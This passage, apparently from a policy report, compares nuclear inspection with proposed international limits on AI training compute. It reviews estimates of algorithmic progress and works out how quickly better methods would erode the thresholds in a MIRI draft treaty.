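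Russia also objected because it had long worried that the IAEA would expand from safeguards into disarmament, and it did not want the agency to develop tools specifically for weapon design work. The IAEA's ordinary mandate is to detect the diversion of nuclear material. This gives it a clear reason to investigate weapon work that uses such material, but its authority over work that uses none is much easier to contest.

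The practical argument was about remarks by Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, who said that "our tools are limited" and that more clarification from the parties would help. The Hill's *(Mis)Reading the IAEA reports on Iran’s nuclear program* (2017), an opinion article, took this as an admission that the agency could not verify Section T. Blanc answered that Amano had reported no failure. He said the IAEA believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with its powers under the Additional Protocol. If those powers were not enough, it could demand access under another section of the agreement, and a refusal could eventually bring back sanctions.

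The IAEA's technical managers reportedly wanted Iran to declare its past weapon work and relevant equipment so that inspectors would have a baseline. Blanc doubted that this would help, because Iran would almost certainly leave things out, and he thought intelligence was more reliable. The managers also wanted the parties to agree on technical specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc feared that a precise list would in effect permit anything just below its limits. Both objections have some force, but even a false declaration can be useful because inspectors can compare it with later evidence, which is how Iraq's early denials were shown to be false.

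Critics and defenders also disagreed about when inspectors should visit. *Iran's Military Sites and the Nuclear Deal*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, argued for routine checks. Inspectors visit Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz without waiting for an accusation, and the same approach could confirm that Iran was not misusing permitted equipment. Blanc preferred that inspectors investigate particular suspicions. Iran repeatedly declared its military sites off limits, although it had sometimes let inspectors in.

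Routine visits would work better for the equipment than for the computer models, because inspectors can return to a machine for explosives tests and see how its owner is using it. A simulation can run on an ordinary computer in any office, so inspectors would usually need a tip to know where to go. None of the tools discussed in 2017 would reliably have produced that tip.

The agreement no longer operates. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran then exceeded its limits step by step. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had been the IAEA's main means of checking Section T. Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, although Russia and China disputed their legality. On 18 October 2025, the date set for the supporting UN resolution to expire, Iran declared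 that the agreement's restrictions had ended.

### Can an attack destroy knowledge?

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed a number of its nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed three of the sites. Israeli officials argued that losing so many experienced people at once would set Iran back years. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor at the IAEA, said that nobody could undo the knowledge Iran had acquired.

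Iraq is the best-documented test of these claims because investigators later had free access to the country. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), a mainly American team, searched it for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Its nuclear findings, reported in *Nuclear*, contain evidence for both sides.

Iraq tried hard to preserve its scientists' knowledge, and inspectors were in the country for much of the time it was doing so. In 1991 Kamel ordered a senior scientist to keep at least one full set of the nuclear documents. From about 1992 the government moved many of the scientists into related military work, which helped maintain their skills. It stopped former weapon scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and in the late 1990s it raised their pay. The ISG also found that two scientists from the enrichment programmes had kept documents and technology in the hope of resuming work.

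Yet the ISG concluded that Iraq's "intellectual capital decayed" after 1991 and that its ability to restart the programme declined steadily. The economy had shrunk, and the scientists were busy with reconstruction and other military projects. The designer of one of Iraq's centrifuges told the group that reviving such a complicated effort would have been impossible in the conditions of 2002. This contradicts a judgement in the 1998 FAS compilation that Iraq lacked only fissile material for a bomb.

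The two sides are partly talking about different things. Drawings and knowledge of basic physics can survive almost any attack, because people keep copies and can train successors. A working organisation that can make the parts, test them and correct its mistakes is easier to lose. Iraq's organisation decayed without a campaign of assassination, which suggests that killing scientists could do lasting damage if a state cannot replace them. But Iraq was also under sanctions and inspection, with its main facilities in ruins, and the ISG could not separate the effects of these conditions. Iran had decades of nuclear experience and more trained people than Iraq ever had, so Iraq's decline is a poor guide to how long Iran would take to recover.

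Inspectors could not certify the result of even a successful attack. They could confirm that a building was in ruins or, with good information, that a particular scientist had died, but they would still need to know whom the scientist had taught and who held the files. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 attacks, which made such questions harder to investigate.

### Verifying activity and verifying knowledge

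In all these cases inspectors examined traces of activity, such as a progress report, a test site or a scientist's account of a project. They could often show from these that weapon design work had taken place. It was harder to show that the work had stopped, and they never established that a country lacked the knowledge to resume it.

A ban on an activity can be useful even if inspectors cannot routinely detect breaches. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone, a government caught with bomb simulations could argue that calculation is not "manufacture". Under Section T, proof that Iran had run such simulations would have been enough to establish a breach. The consultants of 1946 wanted the same simplicity in their rule on uranium mines. Such a rule makes a leaked file or a defector's evidence more useful, though no more likely to appear.

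These states admitted inspectors in unusual circumstances. Iraq had lost a war, South Africa and Libya had chosen to give up their programmes, and Iran was bargaining for relief from sanctions. Inspectors of AI research would need similar powers from states that had not been defeated and intended to continue the research.

An AI regime modelled on the Iraqi monitoring plan would monitor chips and assume that every party knows the best training methods. But the IAEA could tolerate some undetected computer studies in Iraq because Iraq still needed fissile material, whereas a successful AI study may reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

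## How fast algorithms improve, and whether the gains depend on scale

The designers of a regime that counts chips need to know how quickly better methods reduce the number a developer needs. For language models, central estimates of the yearly reduction in required compute range from about twofold to sixtyfold. Some of that spread comes from poor data and some from differences in what the estimates measure. Work since late 2025 has raised the further problem that some important methods save a great deal for developers with a lot of compute but little for anyone else.

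### The gain as a function of compute

Packing short texts into one slot halves the compute for both small and large models. The gain from other methods may vary with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the compute used by the old method. If training a model by an old method A takes C operations, and a new method A′ reaches the same performance with only C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C).

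In the invented example below, one new method has a constant gain of 2. The other's gain starts at 2 and doubles each time the old method's compute rises tenfold.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Constant gain | Compute now needed | Growing gain | Compute now needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 8 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²² | 2 | 5 × 10²¹ | 32 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
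| 10²⁴ | 2 | 5 × 10²³ | 128 | 7.8 × 10²¹ |

A researcher who tested both methods only at 10¹⁸ FLOP could not tell them apart. The growing gain can also mislead someone studying the field's history. If developers adopted that method once and then increased their budgets a hundredfold, the measured gain would rise from 2 to 8, and an observer might think they had made further discoveries.

### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

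The debate starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which relies mostly on published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. It compares the models by their loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text.

They began with a known rule of thumb for how loss falls as models grow:

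L = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants to estimate from the data. The researchers then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage each year, so a 2020 model would perform like a larger 2015 model trained on more text. Fitting the equation with this assumption implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

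Compounding a rate like this from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Later writers often attach the number to 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and noted that their data did not directly show a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. They also estimated that physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years and so contributed more than improved methods did.

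Their main model assumed that a year's progress gave the same percentage gain at every scale. They also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, so that the gain could depend on scale, and these fitted almost as well. They could not tell from the historical record which was right, and they warned that their extrapolation did not account for possible scale dependence.

### Estimates from benchmarks

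In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues from the research institute Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, gave a new estimate of algorithmic progress based on tests such as mathematics and coding problems. Models soon reach the top marks on any one test, which makes it hard to compare them over long periods, so the paper combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability.

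To estimate how much capability a developer gains from compute alone, they then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family had four models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. They attributed any improvement in other models that compute didn't explain to better methods. By this method, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold per year, but the estimate depended heavily on the choice of family. LLaMA 2 alone gave about 4 times a year and LLaMA 3.1 about 20, and the full uncertainty range was 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. They lacked the data to test whether gains depend on scale, so they again assumed that gains do not.

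In 2025, the researcher Parker Whitfill identified a statistical weakness in estimates of this kind. The 2024 study treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. If groups with small budgets publish only their unusually efficient models, while groups with large budgets publish everything, small models will look nearly as good as large ones. The analysis will then underestimate the contribution of compute and overestimate that of methods. Other patterns would bias the results in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the people behind the 2024 study, reports that if Whitfill's argument holds, progress could be as much as nine times slower than the study found, and concedes that the rebuttal may be devastating.

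### Catching up and moving ahead

A third estimate, also from December 2025, is much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at how quickly later developers match a result someone has already achieved. MIRI favours international restrictions on AI research, and rapid progress would strengthen its case, but the paper's method is simple enough for others to check.

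For each of a series of scores on a combined index of ten tests, the analysis identified the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these points shows how fast the minimum compute needed for that score fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. In one pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the newer model came out seven and a half months after its predecessor and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year.

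The individual lines range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that such results showed the method was unreliable, and noted that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. The MIRI author replied that removing the suspect models barely changed the results, but settled on a more cautious overall estimate of 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress.

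Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat a known result. Frontier progress is the gain in what the most capable developers can achieve on a given budget when they use better methods. Researchers can measure catch-up progress from release dates, scores and compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing things nobody can test, such as how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with the budgets of 2023.

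Followers also have an advantage over pioneers because they know the result is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early distilled model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train, but the larger model had to be trained first. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for estimating how soon a smaller developer might reproduce a dangerous ability, but of little use for predicting when a new one will appear.

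The estimates so far are easier to compare side by side. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals and others are judgements, so they are not strictly equivalent.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a given accuracy in predicting text | about 3-fold | 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a given score on combined tests, among leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
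| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute anyone has used to match an earlier score | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, later essay | A personal best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Such figures can agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known ones that all imply halving in six to eight months. One is the 2024 estimate for training, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and the third comes from the falling price of running finished models, which does not confirm a fall in the cost of training them.

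### Better ideas or better data

A tenfold gain every year would mean a millionfold gain in six years. Epoch AI found this hard to reconcile with the fairly similar internal designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart. It considered two explanations. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and a few methods may have become more valuable as budgets grew.

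Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the gains, although he also saw signs that new methods were starting to contribute more. Developers once trained on raw web pages and now spend billions of dollars on filtering, rewriting and generating text. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by comparing older and newer model designs and text collections. On what they called a naive reading of their result, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Gundlach and colleagues give data a smaller role because, in published comparisons, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency.

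The distinction matters somewhat for verification because a person can pass on a training method in conversation but not a collection of training text. The text is a large file, often assembled at great expense, though it can be copied like a weights file. The estimates in the table combine gains from both, so they probably overstate how much a developer would gain from the ideas alone.

### Testing old methods against new ones

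Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, rebuilt older methods and trained models with them to try to find where a 22,000-fold gain could have come from. They published their paper in November 2025 and later released a revision with substantially different totals.

They first ran an ablation, replacing one component of a small modern model at a time with an older or alternative version and measuring the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most changes had little effect. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and moving a step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Different schedules for slowing the learning during training changed it by less than 5 per cent.

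Multiplying the separate gains, along with the gain from the main design change described below, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the complete modern model with the complete old one. They suggest that modern components work best with one another, so putting a single old part into a new model does more harm than that part did in its original setting. Combining the gains claimed in individual papers will therefore overestimate the total.

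The next experiments varied the scale. The old model was an LSTM, a design that reads text in order and carries a running memory of what came before. The modern one was a transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that nearly all large language models now use, which relates the words of a passage to one another directly. The group trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million adjustable values for the transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, they found that it fell as a power of compute:

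- transformer: loss proportional to C^−0.093
- LSTM: loss proportional to C^−0.067

With ten times the compute, the transformer's remaining loss falls by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent. Setting the two losses equal shows that a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72, to match an LSTM that used C. The gain f(C) is C divided by that amount, so it grows as C^0.28 and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. This is close to the growing gain in the invented example. The measured gain also grew over the range tested, from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4, which takes far more compute to reach.

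An early transformer without four later refinements had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089. Those refinements therefore seem to help by about the same factor at every scale tested.

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. A rule from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling after its lead author, put most of any increase into the model. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the later rule is correct and calculated, without running an experiment, how much computing the earlier one would waste. The waste grows at large scales.

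They then extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers trained under the old rule gives a 352-fold gain, and the new rule gives a further 3.7-fold. Everything else gives 2.6-fold, mostly from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word. The group took its figure for these designs from other papers. Allowing for rounding, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the group compared their shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

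At the scale of the ablations, by contrast, the measured gain was 7.9, and generous allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into units raise it only to about 76. A developer restricted to very small models would therefore have seen a gain of less than 100 while developers at the frontier saw gains in the thousands. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the group estimated the gain from methods at perhaps 20, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

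The steady rise in efficiency found in older estimates could therefore come largely from using the transformer at ever larger scales, since compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. The same series of recent models appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

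### How far the result can be trusted

The experiments used tiny models, and the total depends on extrapolating their results by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, discussing the first version of the paper, called this a heroic extrapolation and noted that scale dependence might change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total moved from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. In every version most of the gain still came from the two scale-dependent changes, so that finding is more robust than the total.

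The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the group may have understated how much newer methods depend on scale. It assigned mixture-of-experts designs a constant gain of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one paper that found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both papers, the gain kept growing with compute.

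*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models what happens when AI systems do AI research, treats it as conclusively shown that progress so far has favoured large scales. That seems too strong, because the evidence comes from one group's small experiments and a long extrapolation. Still, the usual assumption of equal gains at every scale has little support, since the earlier studies adopted it without being able to test it properly.

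### What happens after pre-training

These experiments all concern pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since 2024 many have used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This has produced reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

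Pre-training loss does not capture gains from reasoning and other post-training methods. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models on certain science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute, and another that individual post-training methods are usually equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much. These are one-off gains on particular tasks, and nobody outside the companies has enough information about post-training compute to calculate an annual rate. Reasoning models also need more compute to run, so part of the saving in training chips is offset by the chips needed to run them later.

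It is unknown whether these gains depend on scale. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and small models seem to stop improving earlier than large ones. For these reasons, Forethought considers strong scale dependence likely, but says there is no conclusive evidence. According to Epoch AI's essay, abilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, which fits less well with strong scale dependence. Better data would explain that improvement more easily than methods that need ever more compute.

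### Which kind of idea resembles a bomb design

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could do nothing with their design because they had no plutonium. An AI method with a constant gain, by contrast, helps a developer with ten chips in the same proportion as one with ten thousand. A scale-dependent method is closer to the nuclear case because most of its value goes to those who already have a lot of compute. If most future advances are scale-dependent, counting chips also limits what a developer can gain from ideas, which is why Forethought expects a cap on training runs to hold up better than older estimates implied.

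Even then, the resemblance is incomplete. Large developers gain most from scale-dependent methods, but small ones still gain something, and distillation lets them benefit from others' large models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines whether developers with modest budgets can catch up with the leaders, and concludes that including scale-dependent progress would not change its results. In its model, modest-budget developers still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress continues to be shared across the field.

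A compute budget that was once considered large also now requires few chips. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain in the thousands at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is roughly what four of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a hundred days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. A state that hid a few hundred such chips would be well above the scale at which transformers far outperform LSTMs. It would lack only the methods that require even larger budgets to be useful, and no study has measured how much of future progress those methods will provide.

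## How better methods wear away a limit on physical inputs

A limit on training compute stays where negotiators put it, while the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, an ability that needs compute T today will need

T / gᵗ

after t years. Rearranging this gives the time until the requirement falls to some limit L:

t = log(T / L) / log g

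The delay is proportional to the logarithm of T/L, the margin between a dangerous ability and the limit, so each tenfold increase in that margin adds the same delay. A tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years if g = 3 and ten months if g = 16.

### A draft agreement with numbers in it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) includes a draft treaty specific enough to test against this formula. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The main numerical limits are as follows.

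| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run may exceed this |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of a model that predates the agreement may exceed this |
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report any larger run in advance and get approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any larger cluster of chips must be in a declared, monitored site |

The ban starts slightly below the scale of leading models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly as a buffer against better methods. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the cluster limit by accident.

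An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the draft's standard number format. Sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed for a year deliver about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Once better methods have cut the compute needed for an ability fivefold, from 10²⁴ FLOP to 2 × 10²³, someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size can reproduce it in a year. After a hundredfold cut, the ability needs only 10²² FLOP.

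| Yearly gain, g | Years until a year-long run on 16 H100s is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

A developer who uses the sixteen chips this way breaks the agreement, because a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP needs approval, but no inspector visits the hardware. By the date in the last column, the developer no longer breaks any rule.

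Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work faster than this, because they use a less precise number format and 50 per cent utilisation. They calculate that sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, which they call "somewhat impractical". On those figures, a year-long run would be enough once better methods halved the computation needed, which takes under eight months at g = 3.

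The limit on further training is even weaker. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation reach 10²³ FLOP in six months, even without better methods. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already existed in mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many large models. The draft tries to stop people from substantially improving these models, not from using them, but someone with a small cluster could improve them undetected, given enough time.

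### Choosing a value for g

In the table, 3 and 6 are the two central estimates by Ho and colleagues, and 16 is MIRI's median rate for catch-up progress. The catch-up rate is the better guide for an ability at the 10²⁴ scale, because developers can learn from models that already exist at that scale.

The value of 1.5 comes from small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the total gain was less than 100-fold over about eleven years, or at most 1.52-fold a year. But each run used less than a millionth of the computation that sixteen H100s can do in a year. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At that rate the two waiting times are 2.2 and 6.2 years, so the top row of the table is a best case that probably does not apply to clusters of this size.

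Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. Another method that good would reduce the compute needed for a capability from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which an unmonitored cluster could perform within a year once its owner learned of the method. Steady progress at 3-fold a year would at least give the coalition some warning that its limits were failing. Methods other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if such a method succeeded.

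The formula could err in the other direction because it assumes that an agreement leaves the pace of research unchanged. The draft would also ban much of the research that produces these gains, which would lower g if the ban worked.

MIRI is worried about superintelligence, which also can't be built with 10²⁴ FLOP today. Nobody knows how much compute it would take. If it would take 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods, a figure chosen only for illustration, better methods would bring it within the 10²⁴ limit in 6.3 years at g = 3 and in 2.5 years at g = 16.

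### How the centrifuge shrank the enrichment plant

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar loss of visibility. Barnard and colleagues warned in 1946 that enriching uranium would not necessarily always take a huge effort, and the gas centrifuge soon proved them right. Early American enrichment relied heavily on gaseous diffusion, which uses hundreds or thousands of large compressors to push uranium gas through barriers. A centrifuge instead separates the gas by spinning it at very high speed.

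A diffusion plant uses 10,000 watts per square metre, while a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, comparable to a building where people prepare food (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). One diffusion plant used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, while a small centrifuge plant could run on a single diesel generator (Kemp, reproduced in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Centrifuge plants therefore lacked the heat and power lines that had made enrichment easy to notice.

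Officials foresaw this. Wellerstein (2012), discussing Kemp's history of the centrifuge in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, recounts that American scientists more or less abandoned the machine during the Second World War. Engineers revived it after the war. In a report for the US Atomic Energy Commission, published decades later by the National Security Archive, a contractor judged that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. Time's *Atoms at Retail* said that "Mao, Castro, Nasser or whoever" might soon have a bomb.

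Of those three, only Mao got one, but many countries learned to build centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic machine without foreign help. Because secret plants are also very hard to detect, he argued that institutions built to control technology would no longer be enough, and that governments should turn to the motives for wanting a bomb.

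An interviewer for MIT News' *3 Questions* told Kemp that many countries that developed centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. Kemp replied that most states probably valued their economic and security ties more than a bomb. He also named a barrier that better technology had not removed, the need to be able to run a research programme. Libya lacked that ability, and possibly Iraq did too.

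The centrifuge thus weakened physical control without causing the rush to build bombs that *Atoms at Retail* had predicted. But a state loses little commercially by stopping short of a bomb, whereas a company that stops short of a more capable AI model may lose most of its business. Political restraint would therefore have to be stronger in AI than it was in Kemp's cases.

Centrifuges made weapons material easier to produce, but a bomb still required just as much of it, so inspectors could still look for missing uranium. Even so, Iran worked on enrichment in secret for more than fifteen years before outsiders revealed the programme in 2002. Wood and colleagues warned that a state could also switch a declared plant from fuel to weapons material before other governments had time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own plan. It leaves AI chips in existence,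 so a state that withdrew from the agreement could quickly start a large training run.

### The dispute over the significant quantity

A better bomb design can reduce the material needed, which is closer to how a better training method reduces the compute needed. The IAEA uses a measure called the significant quantity to define how much material matters. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's current values as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

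Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that these values were too high for a skilled designer. The paper published by NPEC restates the group's position that the values have no valid technical basis and should be cut by a factor of about eight.

Under the IAEA's definition, significant quantities allow for unavoidable losses in processing and manufacture, and should not be confused with critical masses, the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA uses them to set a goal for inspections. On this reading, a significant quantity is a planning standard, and it is not wrong just because an expert could make a weapon with less material.

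That answers the charge of bad physics better than it answers the policy complaint. If making a bomb "cannot be excluded" above a certain amount, readers will assume that it can be excluded below that amount, which the critics deny. But lowering the value would not make measurements more accurate. At large plants, ordinary measurement error can already hide more than 8 kg of plutonium. If the value were one-eighth as large, there would be many more plants where accounting alone could not meet the IAEA's goal.

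The glossary still gave 8 kg for plutonium in 2022, almost thirty years after the critics wrote to the agency. Official thresholds are evidently hard to change once an inspection system depends on them. Nuclear inspectors can tolerate a figure that may be eight times too high, because physics keeps the error from growing much larger. At g = 3, the error in a fixed limit on compute grows by a factor of eight in less than two years.

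### More access for small developers, more performance for large ones

Better methods lower the cost of repeating an old result, and they also let a developer with a large budget do something new. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first of these the access effect and the second the performance effect. They write a model's performance as

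p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on training compute, and f improves each year as methods get better and chips get cheaper. The access effect is the fall in the i needed for a fixed p. The performance effect is the rise in the p that a fixed i will buy. As an example of falling costs, training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

They illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has much more capable models. In this account, the developers with the most compute encounter dangerous abilities before anyone else. This gives them time to warn governments and prepare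 defences, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

The erosion formula gives the length of that interval if T/L is set to the ratio between the two compute budgets. A leader that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP uses 500 times as much compute as sixteen H100s can supply in a year. The owner of the small cluster is therefore 5.7 years behind at g = 3 and 2.2 years behind at g = 16.

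A cap on training shortens this lead. The MIRI draft bars anyone from training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, only five times what the unmonitored cluster can do in a year. The interval therefore falls to 1.5 years at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 16. The cap keeps everyone further from the most dangerous abilities, but if one emerges below the cap, lawful developers will have had less time to prepare. Scher and colleagues would accept that trade because they expect some AI-enabled weapons, possibly including biological weapons, to be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against.

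Pilz and colleagues discuss several reasons why the gap between developers might differ from what their simple model predicts. The gap widens because leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and keep many of their best methods private. It narrows where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has almost no room to improve. A company that publishes its model's weights closes the gap at once for anyone who downloads them.

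### The case for verifying compute alone

A regime could accept this erosion and regulate only large amounts of compute. If a few leading companies reach the worst risks first, inspectors can cover those risks by watching them, which Pilz and colleagues think would help "at least for a time". Small laboratories and universities could carry on as before, and inspectors would not need to ask what anybody knows.

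*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could eventually verify compliance with agreements covering activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They could do this by several largely independent routes, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor the traffic between them, and whistleblowers. Much of the necessary hardware does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

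How long such a regime would last depends on the smallest cluster governments can find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Suppose a dangerous ability first takes 10,000 H100s working for a year, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At g = 3 it would take only 1,000 chips after 2.1 years and 100 chips after 4.2 years. At g = 1.5 those reductions would take nearly 6 years and more than 11. Someone who expects slow progress, or who wants only a few years' delay, can reasonably settle for verifying compute alone. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and at any plausible value of g a compute limit would need frequent revision to last that long.

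Some dangerous abilities may never need much compute. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they worry that specialised biological tools could be an exception. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is a hundredth of the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require reports.

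It is also easier to establish that a limit is being obeyed than that it works. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, somebody still has to work out whether that limit addresses the danger. Inspectors could keep reporting compliance after the limit had stopped mattering.

### Keeping the limits up to date

One remedy is to lower the limits as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would give this job to a technical body whose director could cut the limits at once in an emergency. The cut would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. Either could therefore block a lower limit if it had more to gain from the old one.

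To set the right figure, the technical body would need to know how fast methods were improving. Under the draft, inspectors could examine the code of approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and test the resulting models. This would give the body some evidence of progress among developers who comply, but it would miss any who had found better methods and kept them secret.

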